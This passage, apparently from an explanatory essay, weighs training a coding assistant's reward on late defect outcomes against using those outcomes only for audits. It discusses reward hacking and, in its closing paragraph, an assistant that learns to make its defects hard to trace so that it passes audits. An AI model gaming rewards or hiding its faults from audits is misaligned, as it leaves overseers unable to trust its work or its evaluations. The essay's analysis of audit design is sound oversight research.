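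For a coding assistant today, retraining the reward model on late outcomes still seems worth the risk. The edit that discards errors is an ordinary mistake that engineers failed to foresee, and outcomes are the best way to find such mistakes. The case for keeping outcomes out of training gets stronger as models get better at finding ways to score well that nobody would approve of. Nobody has compared the two approaches on a task whose outcomes take months to arrive.

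### Auditing as slow training

A compromise is to use late outcomes only for audits. The reward comes entirely from foresight, and the company uses the defect count to decide whether the trained model is good enough to keep.

An audit gives a model much less information than training on the defect labels does. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a tenth of edits cause defects, the labels on 72,000 edits carry up to about 34,000 bits. It would be very hard for a model to learn a detailed way of gaming the defect count from one bit every 180 days.

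But a company that fails an audit will change something and try again. If it keeps revising the reward until a model passes, it is selecting rewards by their late outcomes. If a model trained on a bad reward has a 10% chance of passing, by luck or because its defects are hard to trace, and the company tries ten bad rewards, the chance that at least one model passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

The company will also want to know why a model failed, so its engineers will read the defect reports and revise the reward to prevent similar faults. The revised reward then reflects far more than one bit of information about the outcome. Ye and Benton's procedure for rewriting the proxy's instructions goes further by turning audit data into training data. Every 50 updates, it collects about 100 expert judgements to check whether the policy has got worse, then keeps them for the next revision of the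 proxy.

Repeatedly auditing and revising the reward is therefore a slow way of training on late outcomes, with people making the updates. It still offers some protection if they make only the changes they can justify without citing the defect count. An engineer could easily justify penalising discarded errors, but she would struggle to justify a bonus for spreading changes across many files. Having software refit the reward after every audit removes this protection.

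The company can make its audits more trustworthy by withholding some outcomes from everyone who revises the reward and by recording how many revisions it has tried. It should also have engineers closely inspect a random sample of edits with no reported defects, because an assistant that had learned to make its defects hard to trace would pass any audit based on traced defects, however many outcomes the company had withheld.
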